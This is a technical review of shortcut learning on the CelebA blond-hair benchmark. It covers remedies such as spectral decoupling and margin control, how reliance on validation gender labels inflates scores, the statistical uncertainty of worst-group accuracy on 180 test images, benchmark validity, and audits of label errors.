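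In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) argue that networks neglect useful features when another feature is quick to learn and classifies most images correctly. Those images soon have large margins and stop influencing training, so the network learns their other features slowly or not at all. On CelebA, a network that becomes confident early on that men are not blond gets little further training from the 66,874 images of non-blond men, although it could learn from them how to judge a man's hair colour.

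Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large scores:

loss = log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ / 2) × m²

With λ at 0.1, for example, this loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.63, where the model gives the right answer a probability of 84%. Beyond that point, more confidence raises the penalty more than it lowers the log loss. Easy images therefore keep some influence, and training still pushes the network to learn other features. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that the penalty separates the learning of different features in a simplified model of very wide networks.

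An experiment on handwritten digits suggests that the penalty does not remove the shortcut. The researchers coloured the digits red or green so that colour usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in testing. Ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test and spectral decoupling scored 68.4%. When shown blank images with only the misleading colour, both networks were right just 9.4% of the time, so both had learned to use colour. But the network trained with the penalty made less confident predictions from colour, and the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present. The researchers tuned all the methods on the test conditions, so the experiment is better evidence of how the penalty works than of how well it would perform elsewhere.

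On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%, averaged over ten runs. These results used a modified version that pulls the scores towards a target instead of towards zero. Each hair class has its own target and penalty strength, which makes four settings to choose. The loss itself uses no gender labels.

#### Equal margins

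Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* why a network would use gender at all. The hair in a photograph is supposed to determine its label, so a network could in principle reach zero loss from the hair alone.

Their answer comes from linear models and resembles the memorisation account Sagawa and colleagues gave in 2020. When a linear model can separate its training data perfectly, ordinary training moves towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. The model can need smaller weights to use a strong shortcut for most examples and memorise noise for the exceptions than to use the true feature.

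They demonstrated this with 1,000 artificial examples in which the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time and had a signal ten times as large as the true feature's. The model classified every training example correctly. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing, even though one of its inputs gave the label exactly. The model had fewer parameters than training examples, so excess size did not cause the failure.

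A model that depends on the shortcut has larger margins on examples where the shortcut is right than where it is wrong. Puli and colleagues therefore proposed losses that favour equal margins, which they call margin control or MARG-CTRL. They prove that in their artificial task, a linear model with exactly equal margins on all training examples uses only the true feature. The proof requires fewer parameters than examples, which is not true of a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA, so the evidence for these losses on CelebA is experimental.

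Spectral decoupling is one of their four losses, and another uses a gentler, logarithmic penalty. The other two reverse direction once the margin is large enough. One of these, for instance, replaces m in the log loss with

m × (1 − σ(m / T))

where σ is the function 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) and T is a setting. If T is 1, this quantity rises to 0.278 when the margin is about 1.28 and then falls, so the loss starts to increase again. For CelebA they used versions with different settings for the two hair classes, because forcing the same margin on unequal classes could lead the network to answer "not blond" every time.

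When validation gender labels were used to choose the settings, models trained with the four losses had worst-group accuracies between 79.4% and 82.8%, compared with 72.8% for ordinary training and 75.2% for JTT. The comparison reports only worst-group accuracy. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the standard deviation for ordinary training was 9.4 points. When the four groups were also cut to equal size, a model trained with one of the losses reached 89%, and many of the images it still misclassified appeared to have the wrong hair label.

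The theory could also explain why scores for ordinary training vary so much between papers. A high learning rate and a strong penalty on the parameters can stop margins from growing, much as MARG-CTRL does. Puli and colleagues tried eight combinations of these two settings, and ordinary training exceeded 60% with only two. All the MARG-CTRL losses exceeded 70% with every combination, though the researchers used gender labels to tune each loss's other settings.

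### Gender labels in the validation set

JTT requires choosing how long the first round of training lasts and how many copies to make of each listed image. Spectral decoupling requires four settings on CelebA. Every method also needs a learning rate and a stopping point. Researchers usually try many combinations and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which they can calculate only if they have gender labels for that set.

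To measure how much this helps, Liu and colleagues repeated their selection using average validation accuracy, and Puli and colleagues used the mean of the accuracies on blond and non-blond images, which also requires no gender labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy under each selection criterion and includes two other methods that train a pair of networks. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and gives more weight to the images that the biased one performs poorly on. Correct-n-Contrast uses a first network to estimate the groups, then trains a second to produce similar representations for images with the same hair label across groups.

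| Method | Comparison | Chosen with gender labels | Chosen without |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| JTT | Liu and colleagues | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | Liu and colleagues | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | Liu and colleagues | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Ordinary training | Puli and colleagues | 72.8% | 57.5% |
| JTT | Puli and colleagues | 75.2% | 53.3% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | Puli and colleagues | 81.1% | 67.8% |
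| Spectral decoupling | Puli and colleagues | 81.4% | 70.3% |
| Best MARG-CTRL loss in each column | Puli and colleagues | 82.8% | 76.7% |

JTT's worst-group accuracy fell by half in the JTT paper's own test, to below the 47.2% that tuned ordinary training reached. It also fell below ordinary training in the comparison by Puli and colleagues. Worst-group accuracy dropped less with the four MARG-CTRL losses and stayed above 70% for all of them.

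Average accuracy is a poor guide for choosing settings because blond men are only 182 of the 19,867 validation images. If a new setting raised accuracy on them from 40% to 80%, the average would rise by less than 0.4 points, and a slight drop in accuracy on non-blond women would cancel the gain. Averaging the accuracies of the two hair classes gives blond men more weight, because they are 6% of the blond images, so the same improvement would add about 1.2 points.

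Labeling a validation set takes much less work than labeling the whole training set. Liu and colleagues cut CelebA's validation set to 993 images, of which about nine would be blond men, and JTT still scored 82.2%. But as they acknowledge, whoever labels those images must already know that gender is the problem. Results from a method tuned this way show how well it fixes a known shortcut with few labels, but they give less evidence about shortcuts nobody has noticed.

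Later tables often blur the distinction between methods that use no gender labels and methods that use them only for validation. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists JTT's 81.1% among methods that use no gender labels in training or validation, although JTT's settings were chosen with validation gender labels. Luo and colleagues more fairly list JTT twice, at 81.1% with validation labels and 40.6% without.

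### The best scores of 2025 and 2026

Recent progress is clearest among methods that use no gender labels. Li and colleagues reached 84.3% accuracy on the worst group and 88.7% on average, starting from an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. For each hair class, they average the features of its images. An image whose features are closer to the other class's average probably lacks the attribute that usually goes with its label, as a photo of a blond man does, so they assign it to a presumed minority. The midpoint between the minority and majority averages estimates what the class average would be if both groups were equally common. They learn a rescaling of the features that moves all images of the class towards that midpoint, then refit the final layer on equal numbers from the minority and the majority. The adjustment takes a few seconds once the features are available. The method relies on the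 spurious feature being strong enough to pull minority images towards the wrong class, and the researchers note that it may not work for weaker correlations.

Luo and colleagues scored slightly higher in September 2026, with 85.7% and 90.1%. Their method, SAGE, finds likely groups and then generates artificial photographs to balance them:

1. Use CLIP, a network trained on captioned images from the web, to sort the training images of each hair class into clusters that look alike.
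2. Adapt an image generator, Stable Diffusion, so that it can produce new photographs resembling any chosen cluster.
3. Generate as many images as there are in the training set, mostly from rare clusters, and train a ResNet-50 on the real and artificial images together.
4. Generate a small set with equal numbers from each group of similar clusters, and refit the final layer on it, as DFR does with real photographs.

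Changing the cluster while keeping the hair colour fixed changed the gender of the generated faces, so the clusters encoded gender even though no gender labels were used. That information came instead from what CLIP and Stable Diffusion had learned on other data.

Most of the improvement came from the last step, refitting the network's final layer on the small artificial set. This raised an ordinarily trained network's worst-group accuracy from 44.6% to 79.5%, while adding the artificial images to the training set raised it only to 49.8%. Doing both gave 85.7%. The refitting result also depends on the number of images used for each group of clusters. Luo and colleagues set this to 16 in advance, without looking at gender labels or test results, but using 12 would have raised the refitted network's score from 79.5% to 82.6%.

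Scores above 90% come from methods that use gender labels at some stage. In June 2026, Zhao, He and colleagues reported 91.8% accuracy on the worst group and 92.3% on average in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*. Their method, D2CP, trains without gender labels but uses them on the validation set to select the version of the network with the best worst-group accuracy.

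D2CP breaks each photograph into visual "concepts", trains a simple hair classifier on them, and assumes that the concepts with the strongest effect on the classifier's confident answers are spurious. This assumption could fail, since the strongest concept for a hair classifier should be hair, but on CelebA altering the chosen concept mainly changed the apparent gender of the face. D2CP then uses the concept to guess gender labels. It trains one branch of the network to predict hair and another to predict the guessed label, and removes from each branch the directions that the other uses. Both branches train with Group DRO on the guessed groups.

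In the group where the guesses were least accurate, they matched the real gender label on only 50.3% of the training images. Even so, the two-branch design scored 88.7% with guessed labels and 89.8% with real ones. It scored 91.8% with a second set of automatically inferred groups, taken from an earlier method.

The table puts these results beside the older ones. CPT is a method from 2024 that Zhao and colleagues include in their comparison.

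| Method | Year | Use of gender labels | Worst group | Average |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Group DRO | 2019 | Training and choice of settings | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| JTT | 2021 | Choice of settings | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| DFR | 2022 | Fitting the last layer | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| CPT | 2024 | Training | 92.0% | 93.2% |
| *Let Samples Speak* | 2025 | None | 84.3% | 88.7% |
| D2CP | 2026 | Choice of stopping point | 91.8% | 92.3% |
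| SAGE | 2026 | None | 85.7% | 90.1% |

The best of these scores are only slightly above the high 80s. D2CP scores 2.9 points higher than Group DRO did in 2019. If blond men are still the worst group, that is a difference of about five photographs, and a gap that size needs careful checking with so few test images. D2CP also follows CPT in using ViT-B/16, a newer type of network than ResNet-50, and in training a small number of extra inputs while leaving the main parameters frozen. That setup scored 67.4% before Zhao and colleagues added any remedy, compared with the 40% to 47% that several papers report for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. Some of the progress since 2019 may therefore come from better starting points.

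### Image-and-text models that never train on CelebA

All the methods so far train on CelebA's hair labels. CLIP and similar models can attempt the task zero-shot, meaning from written descriptions alone. These models have two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. Their developers train them on images and captions from the web so that an image and its caption get similar lists. To classify a photograph, the user writes a description for each class, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair" and "a photo of a person with brown hair", and picks the class whose list is most similar to the photograph's.

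A zero-shot model is not trained on CelebA, so it cannot learn that only 2% of the men in the dataset are blond or memorise the 1,387 blond men in the training set. The explanations for why ordinary training fails therefore do not apply to it directly. If its own training data contained enough blond men with suitable captions, it may recognise them about as well as it recognises blond women.

Some models apparently recognise blond men almost as well as blond women. In a 2025 test, Qwen2-VL, a model from Alibaba that answers written questions about pictures, recognised 96.6% of blond men and 98.3% of blond women, a gap of 1.7 points. The gap was about 42 points for the ordinarily trained network in the JTT experiments, which recognised 47.2% of blond men and 89.1% of blond women. The two Qwen2-VL figures do not give a worst-group score, which also depends on accuracy for non-blond men and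 women. A model that calls too many people blond will recognise nearly all the blond ones but misclassify more of the others.

The failure can also persist in zero-shot models. They are trained to match images with captions from the web, and they learn to use whatever tends to occur together in that data. If captions mention blond hair more often when the person is a woman, the model will partly associate "blond" with how women look. The wording of the description may add to this, since "blonde" is traditionally the feminine spelling in English and, as a noun, usually refers to a woman. A zero-shot model gets no further training on the task that could correct these associations.

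Larger models are better at recognising most things. In July 2026, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos tested whether size also reduces this problem, using 194 publicly available models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters (*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*). For CelebA, they described people with blond hair using four terms, including "golden" and "platinum blonde", and everyone else using a longer list, including "grey", "auburn" and "bald".

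Larger models tended to score higher on the worst group. The rank correlation between number of parameters and worst-group accuracy was 0.48, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. But models that differ in size often differ in other ways, such as the amount of training data or the image resolution. Sarridis and colleagues therefore picked 11 sets of models that had the same design and training data and differed only in size, which gave 26 comparisons. The larger model did worse on CelebA's worst group in 16 of them, and across all 26 its accuracy on that group was 0.56 points lower on average. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising 1,000 kinds of object, the larger model did better in 25 of the 26 comparisons, and the average gain across all of them was 2.6 points.

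An average loss of half a point is too small to show that increasing model size hurts, but there is no sign that it helps. The overall correlation with size probably reflects other factors that tend to accompany it. Worst-group accuracy correlated more strongly (0.57) with the number of image-text pairs in the training data.

The choice of training data seems to matter too. Models trained on DFN-5B, a collection from which an automatic filter had removed poorly matched pairs, had the highest worst-group accuracy on CelebA, at 86.2%. That is about the same as SAGE, and these models used neither the gender labels nor the hair labels. But models trained on DFNDR-2B, a smaller collection filtered in a similar way, scored 78.0%, so filtering does not guarantee such a result.

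## What a score on 180 test images can show

The leading methods now score within a few points of each other on CelebA's worst group. That group is usually the blond men, and the test set has only 180 photographs of them, so each photograph changes the group's accuracy by 0.56 percentage points. Several published improvements amount to five photographs or fewer, which is too few to tell a better method from luck. The gap between ordinary training and Group DRO is much larger than the sampling error.

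### The error in a single score

Researchers use the 180 images to estimate how a model would do on other photographs of blond men, and a different 180 would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to measure this uncertainty for tests of language models, and the same formula applies here. If a model is right on a proportion p of n images, then

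standard error = √[p × (1 − p) / n]

Group DRO's score of 88.9% on the 180 images has a standard error of 2.3 points, which Sagawa and colleagues printed beside it. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 84.3% to 93.5%. For scores near 50%, the standard error rises to 3.7 points. Average accuracy is far more precise because it uses all 19,962 test images, and its standard error is about 0.2 points.

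With small test sets, this formula can produce intervals that miss the true value too often. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 test items. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which for 160 correct answers out of 180 runs from 83.5% to 92.7%. The choice of formula matters little here, because the Wilson interval is less than a point lower at either end and both intervals are about nine points wide.

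### Comparing two methods

Converting scores into images shows how little separates some methods. The table assumes that blond men are the worst group in every case.

| Comparison | Worst-group accuracy | Gap in images |
|---|---|---:|
| Group DRO without and with the adjustment for group size | 86.7% and 87.8% | 2 |
| Group DRO and D2CP | 88.9% and 91.8% | about 5 |
| Upweighting and Group DRO | 83.3% and 88.9% | 10 |
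| Ordinary training and Group DRO, both tuned | 47.8% and 88.9% | 74 |

The upweighted model and the Group DRO model were tested on the same 180 images, and Miller recommends comparing models item by item in that situation. Some photographs are hard for both models, and an item-by-item comparison cancels out that shared difficulty. If the models had been tested on separate sets of 180 images, the standard error of the difference between them would be 3.6 points, and their 5.6-point gap would be inconclusive.

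Only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help compare the two. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that gets such an image right, as in a coin toss. Suppose the group-size adjustment corrected two errors and introduced none. Two tosses land the same way half the time, so this would be little evidence of an improvement. Five tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time, and six do 3.1% of the time. A gap of five images or fewer between two trained models therefore can't be significant at the usual 5% level, even if the same model is right every time they disagree.

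Whether the ten-image gap between upweighting and Group DRO is significant at the 5% level depends on how many mistakes they share. Upweighting made 30 mistakes on blond men and Group DRO made 20. If 15 of those mistakes were on the same photographs, Group DRO alone was right on 15 images and upweighting alone on five. If the two methods were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would have a probability of 4.1%. With 14 shared mistakes, the probability would be 5.2%. The overlap can't be calculated from the two accuracies, but publishing each model's answers for the 180 images would reveal it with almost no effort.

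### Several photographs of one man

All these calculations treat the images as independent, which they are not. The test set averages about 20 photographs per person, and a man who is blond in one is often blond in others, so the 180 images almost certainly show far fewer than 180 men. If a network misclassifies one man's sandy hair, it will probably make the same mistake in other photographs of him.

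Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, point out that correlated errors of this kind make a test score less certain than its number of examples suggests. A standard approximation for the effective number of images is

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

where m is the number of photographs per person and r is the correlation between a model's errors on two photographs of the same person. To take invented values, suppose that the 180 images showed 36 men five times each and that r was 0.5. The effective number would be 60, and the standard error at 88.9% would rise from 2.3 to 4.1 points.

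CelebA includes an identity number for each photograph, so researchers could calculate the actual correction for repeated photographs of the same person. Such corrections can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Bowyer and colleagues found that even corrected intervals are too narrow when the test set is small. The six-image rule is also weaker when photographs show the same man, because six photographs of him are closer to one independent observation than to six.

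### Tuning and repeated runs

CelebA's validation set is skewed and has 182 images of blond men, so the scores that researchers use to choose settings are as noisy as the final ones. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the Waterbirds validation set partly for this reason, and warned that tuning on a skewed one could be "more challenging and noisy".

Suppose a researcher tries 16 settings that are all truly 89% accurate on blond men. If their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 93% on the validation set by luck. The effect is smaller in practice because all the settings are tested on the same images, so their errors overlap. The extra points disappear on the test set, but if the settings do differ in accuracy, the researcher may have passed over a better one. Bouthillier and colleagues repeated the whole tuning process 20 times on several machine-learning tasks and found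 that tuning added about as much variation as the random starting weights.

Papers often repeat training with several random seeds, which control things like the order of the images. The spread between runs measures how much the result depends on chance in training, but every run is tested on the same 180 photographs. *HSFM* reports 89.2% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points over three runs. That deviation is equivalent to less than half an image, but the sampling error from testing on only 180 images is still about 2.3 points.

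The same results table lists Group DRO at 88.9% ± 2.3 and describes both margins as variation across three runs. But the 2.3 is the sampling error that Sagawa and colleagues calculated from the size of the test group. Group DRO therefore looks ten times less stable than *HSFM*, although the two margins measure different things. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) gives "95% confidence intervals" for CelebA calculated only from the spread of five runs. These intervals leave out the sampling error, and they are too narrow even for the variation between runs, because they use a multiplier of 1.96 when five runs require 2.78.

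Repeating runs is still worthwhile. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language models, variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error on a test of 1,000 questions. Ordinary training on CelebA can vary as much relative to sampling error. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) reports an average worst-group accuracy of 43.4% over ten runs, with a standard error of 2.5 points. That implies a standard deviation between single runs of about 8 points, or 14 images.

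For the better methods, the small number of test images adds more uncertainty than the variation between runs. Group DRO scored 86.9% in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points across runs and a sampling error of about 2.5 points. If some of the mistakes varied randomly between runs, averaging over unlimited runs would reduce the sampling error only to about 2.3 points.

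Averaging helps more for comparing two models on the same items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) considers a programming test with 164 problems, close in size to CelebA's group of blond men. On this test, averaging each model's results over repeated attempts reduces the standard error of an item-by-item comparison from about 4 points to 1 or 2.

Another remedy is to test on more blond men. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend repeated random splits of the data instead of one fixed test set. CelebA has 1,749 images of blond men across its three parts. If researchers rotated people through the test set until every image had been tested once, the standard error for a score of 88.9% would fall to about 0.8 points before correcting for repeated faces. They would have to train each method many times, and the results would not be directly comparable with older scores.

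### Different tests with the same name

Scores from different papers are often not comparable. Group DRO scored 88.9% in the original paper and 80% in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, a difference of 16 images. If both papers used the standard test set, the photographs were the same, so sampling cannot explain the difference. It must come from the training or from how the researchers prepared the images.

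How the images are prepared can matter because CelebA's aligned photographs measure 178 by 218 pixels, while a ResNet-50 usually takes a square image. Cropping to the central square removes the top and bottom 20 rows of pixels, which may include hair. Squeezing the whole photograph into a square keeps the hair but distorts the face. Some researchers shrink the images to save computing time, which leaves less detail.

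Other papers change which images are in the dataset:

| Version | Training images | Blond men in the test set |
|---|---|---:|
| Standard | 162,770, with the original mix | 180 |
| Balanced hair classes, used by *HSFM* | 48,534, half of them blond | 180 |
| CelebA*, also from *HSFM* | 10,200, with 100 each of blond men and non-blond women | 100 |
| Vitry and colleagues | Reduced until hair and gender have a correlation of 0.95 | 180 |

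*HSFM* compares its score after training on the balanced version with the 88.9% that Group DRO reached after training on the standard set. Balancing the hair classes improves accuracy on blond men by itself, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the new method.

CelebA* also changes the test set, to 100 images from each group. Never answering "blond" is right 50% of the time there and 87% of the time on the standard test set, so average accuracies are not comparable either. *HSFM* scored 81.0% on its worst group, with a standard error of 3.9 points. Taking the lowest of four noisy scores also lowers the result. A model that was truly 90% accurate on every group would be expected to score about 87% on its worst group. This effect is usually small on the standard test set, because every group except blond men has at least 2,480 images.

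Vitry and colleagues may have changed the task most. In their other datasets, a correlation of 0.95 means that the label and the spurious attribute match in 95% of training images. If it means the same for CelebA, labeling every woman blond and every man not blond would be right for 95% of their training images, compared with only 55% in the standard training set. *Attention IoU* (2025) builds several training sets with different correlations and compares models trained on them. This is a reasonable way to study the effect of the correlation, but the scores apply only to models trained on those sets.

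"Worst-group accuracy on CelebA" for blond hair can refer to something other than accuracy on blond men. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) uses the phrase for models trained to recognise blond hair using only images of people without the Young label. It forms groups from many other attributes, including arched eyebrows and baldness. One of its scores, 88.3%, is for groups based on the Attractive label but could easily be mistaken for a result on blond men.

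### The case for the benchmark

Bell and colleagues make the strongest case that CelebA measures something useful. They started from the observation that benchmarks for spurious correlation disagree. DFR, which refits a network's last layer, was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a collection of everyday objects in different settings. They therefore proposed three requirements for a valid benchmark:

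1. Ordinary training must fail, meaning that its accuracy differs clearly between groups.
2. Different methods must get different worst-group scores.
3. The benchmark must rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

CelebA easily meets the first two. The 22 methods' scores have a standard deviation of 13.9 points, while the sampling error of a single score is at most 3.7 points if the images are independent. Sampling error would then account for no more than about 7% of the variance between methods. The leading methods are still hard to rank, because 180 images are enough to distinguish a score of 50% from one of 85%, but not to reliably distinguish 87% from 89%.

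The third requirement needs a definition of "similar". Bell and colleagues argue that a benchmark's behaviour depends on how strong the correlation is, how easily a model can learn the spurious attribute, and how hard the intended task is. They combine these in a statistic called K, which compares two networks on the worst test group:

K = log [P(correct labels | images, reweighted model) / P(correct labels | images, ordinary model)]

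Each P is the probability that a model gives to the group's correct labels. The reweighted model has the same design as the ordinary one, but each training image is weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so an image of a blond man counts about 52 times as much as one of a non-blond woman. K is high when this weighting makes the correct labels much more probable.

The values of K, 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, are so small that they seem to be averages per image. If they are, and if the logarithm is natural, the reweighted model typically gives the correct label for a blond man about 11 times the probability that the ordinary model gives it, for example 87% instead of 8%. For Waterbirds, the ratio would be about 4.

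To check the third requirement, Bell and colleagues tested whether pairs of benchmarks agreed less about the 22 methods as the difference in their K grew. The strength of this relationship was 0.34 for CelebA and 0.41 for Waterbirds, but close to zero for MultiNLI, a language benchmark that they rejected. CelebA therefore meets the requirement, but the benchmark closest to it, the chest X-ray collection CheXpert, has a K of only 1.35, so the comparison includes no benchmark very similar to CelebA.

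They also suggest choosing a method for a new dataset by taking the best one from the benchmark with the closest K. This beat the usual approach of choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks on six of eight datasets. CelebA is one of the six, but the two choices scored 87.41% and 87.22% on it, a difference equal to about a third of one test image.

Later research has extended the idea of checking benchmarks against each other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank AI models to check whether tests of the same ability agree and tests of different abilities disagree. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that if models that do better on familiar data also do better on the supposedly difficult data, the benchmark probably contains no harmful spurious correlation. CelebA seems to avoid this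 problem. In the 2019 experiments, using a stronger penalty in ordinary training raised average accuracy by one percentage point but lowered accuracy on blond men, though the drop was only six images.

### What K cannot separate

K is meant to measure difficulty caused by a spurious correlation, but the reweighted model also corrects for rarity. If 2% of women and 2% of men in CelebA were blond, hair and gender would be unrelated. Weighting the four groups equally would still raise the blond images' share of the total weight from 2% to 50%. The reweighted model would then give "blond" a much higher probability, so K could be high without any correlation. Bell and colleagues got almost the same values when they replaced the reweighted model with Group DRO, but Group DRO also gives more weight to a rare group with a high loss, so the problem remains.

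Their experiments with other images show that rarity alone does not always produce a high K. They built a dataset of animals and plants from Asia and Europe with exactly the same group sizes as Waterbirds. The region was hard to recognise from the pictures, so it was a weak shortcut, and K was only 0.22. Covering the backgrounds in Waterbirds with noise also lowered K, although the group sizes stayed the same, so K on Waterbirds does respond to the spurious cue itself.

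The CelebA experiments varied only the strength of the correlation, by changing the mix of images while keeping the total constant. K rose with the correlation, but strengthening the correlation in a dataset of fixed size normally also means including fewer blond men. The high K for CelebA could therefore reflect the link with gender, the shortage of blond men, or both.

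## Errors in the hair and gender labels

Every score so far was computed as if CelebA's labels were correct. If a labeller marked a dark-haired man as blond, a model that judges his hair correctly is counted as wrong. Audits of the labels have found that people often disagree about blond hair but rarely about the Male label. None of the audits measured the error rate among images labelled as blond men. Errors matter most there because it is the smallest group, and even a low error rate in the larger groups could fill it with mislabelled images.

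### How often people disagree about blond hair

Wu and colleagues did the most detailed audit, in which two people independently labeled all 40 attributes on 1,000 random CelebA images, looking only at the cropped face. The two labelers agreed at least 95% of the time on just 12 attributes. They disagreed least on eyeglasses, differing on only three images, all of which showed glasses pushed up onto the head. On high cheekbones they differed on 512 images, so they agreed no more often than two coin tosses would.

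The annotators disagreed about blond hair on 101 images and about Male on 23. They disagreed more often about brown hair (284) and black hair (232), but only 37 times about grey hair. This suggests that they had no shared boundary between blond and brown hair, or between brown and black.

Disagreement on 10% of images is large relative to the share of CelebA's images labeled blond, which is only about 15%. If each annotator called about 150 of the 1,000 images blond, 101 disagreements would mean that they agreed on about 100 blond images, so each would have confirmed only two-thirds of the other's blond labels. The same calculation for Male gives 97%.

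Wu and colleagues also checked the consistency of CelebA's labels. The dataset contains duplicates because the same photograph often appears on several websites, and two copies of a photograph should have the same labels. They used a face-recognition program to find very similar images of the same person, then removed the near-duplicates by eye, which left 5,068 pairs. The two copies had different blond-hair labels in 112 pairs and different Male labels in 12.

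To compare attributes, they divided the number of conflicts by the number that random labels would produce:

inconsistency = conflicting pairs / conflicting pairs expected from random labels

Random labels with the same share of blond images would conflict in about 1,350 pairs. Dividing the actual number of conflicts by this figure gives an inconsistency of 0.083 for blond hair. For Male it is 0.005, the lowest of all 40 attributes. The pairs contain 1,606 blond labels, and for 7% of them the other copy is labeled not blond.

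Some of these conflicts may not be mistakes, since one copy can be brighter than the other, which makes the hair look lighter. But the check misses any error that labellers made on both copies.

### How often the labels are wrong

A label is ambiguous if careful people would disagree about it, and an error if they would agree that it is wrong. To estimate errors, Wu and colleagues checked at least 500 images for each value of an attribute. Two people labelled the images and discussed their disagreements until they agreed. The Male label was wrong for 21 of the 500 images that had it (4.2%), and its absence was wrong for 1 of the 563 that did not (0.18%).

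The researchers checked labels for only the 12 attributes that people label consistently, which leaves out blond hair. The most similar attribute they checked was grey hair, where 17% of the positive labels and 3.8% of the negative ones were wrong. They suggest that an unclear definition may have caused these errors, and blond hair could have the same problem.

*MAAD-Face* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) reports the only direct check of the blond label. For each attribute, human evaluators judged 50 random images with the label and 50 without it. They agreed with 47 of the 50 blond labels, 47 of the 50 non-blond labels, and all 100 labels for Male. The researchers describe these results as indicators only. The sample is small, so three errors in 50 gives an error rate of 6% with a 95% interval from about 2% to 16%. A random set of 50 blond images would also include only about three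 men.

| Check | Blond_Hair | Male |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, 1,000 images (Wu and colleagues) | Differ on 101 | Differ on 23 |
| CelebA's labels on 5,068 duplicate pairs (Wu and colleagues) | Conflict in 112 | Conflict in 12 |
| Labels against an agreed answer, at least 500 images per value (Wu and colleagues) | Not checked | 4.2% of positive and 0.18% of negative labels wrong |
| Labels against evaluators, 50 images per value (Terhörst and colleagues) | 6% of positive and 6% of negative labels wrong | No errors |

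### Estimates for whole images

*A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least a third of the images have one or more incorrect labels. This figure covers all 40 labels, so it is little evidence of how often the hair label is wrong. If errors were independent, an average error rate of 1% per label would be enough to produce it. The paper also concludes that classifiers do badly on many attributes because the labels are poor, not because the attributes are hard to predict. It warns that CelebA may be unsuitable as a general benchmark for imbalanced classification, where one class is much rarer than the other, as in the blond-hair task.

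Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues (2022) give the other figure, more than 30,000 mislabelled images, in *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data*. They carefully reviewed 100 random images, judged 15 to be mislabelled and estimated the total for the full dataset from that rate. With so small a sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 47,000. They considered only a few labels, such as smiling, eyeglasses, necklaces and the absence of a beard, and did not include hair colour or gender.

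Their main aim was to find errors automatically. They trained a network four times, each time holding back a different quarter of the images, and scored each image's labels with the network that had not trained on it. A label's quality score is the probability the network gives it, and an image's overall score depends mostly on its worst label. Of the 100 images with the lowest scores, 67 were mislabelled, about 4.5 times the rate in the random sample. Speth and Hand (2019) had already proposed an automated search for mislabelled CelebA images in *Automated Label Noise Identification for Facial Attribute Recognition*.

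Using such a search on the blond label would be risky, because an ordinarily trained network often gives "blond" a low probability when the person is a man, even if his hair is plainly blond. Correctly labelled blond men would therefore rank high among the suspected errors. Deleting every flagged image or flipping its label could remove much of the group that the benchmark is meant to test, so people would have to check the flagged images.

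### How errors from a large group flood a small one

No audit has measured how often labellers wrongly marked non-blond men as blond. If the rate were 1%, for illustration, about 669 of the 66,874 non-blond men in the training set would be mislabelled as blond. They would make up 48% of the 1,387 training images labelled as blond men. In the test set, the same rate would account for 75 of the 180 men labelled blond.

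Errors in the other direction hardly affect the larger group. If labellers marked 1% of blond men as non-blond, they would add about 14 images to the more than 66,000 of non-blond men.

Women mislabelled as male can also make up much of the blond male group. If 1% of the 22,880 blond women had the Male label, they would account for 229 of the 1,387 blond men, or 17%. The overall error rate of 4.2% that Wu and colleagues found is compatible with a much larger share or a smaller one. If 4.2% of the 68,261 training images with the Male label showed women, there would be about 2,870 such images. If 24% of those women were blond, like women in the dataset generally, about 690 would be in the blond male group, which is half of it. But if the error rate among blond men were also 4.2%, only 58 of them would be women.

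Errors in the hair and gender labels shift measured accuracy on blond men in opposite directions. A model that judges hair correctly is marked wrong on every dark-haired man labelled blond, which lowers the measured accuracy. Blond women labelled male usually raise it, because even models trained in the ordinary way classify most blond women correctly. Measured accuracy could therefore be higher or lower than the model's accuracy on actual blond men.

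### Why the real figures may differ

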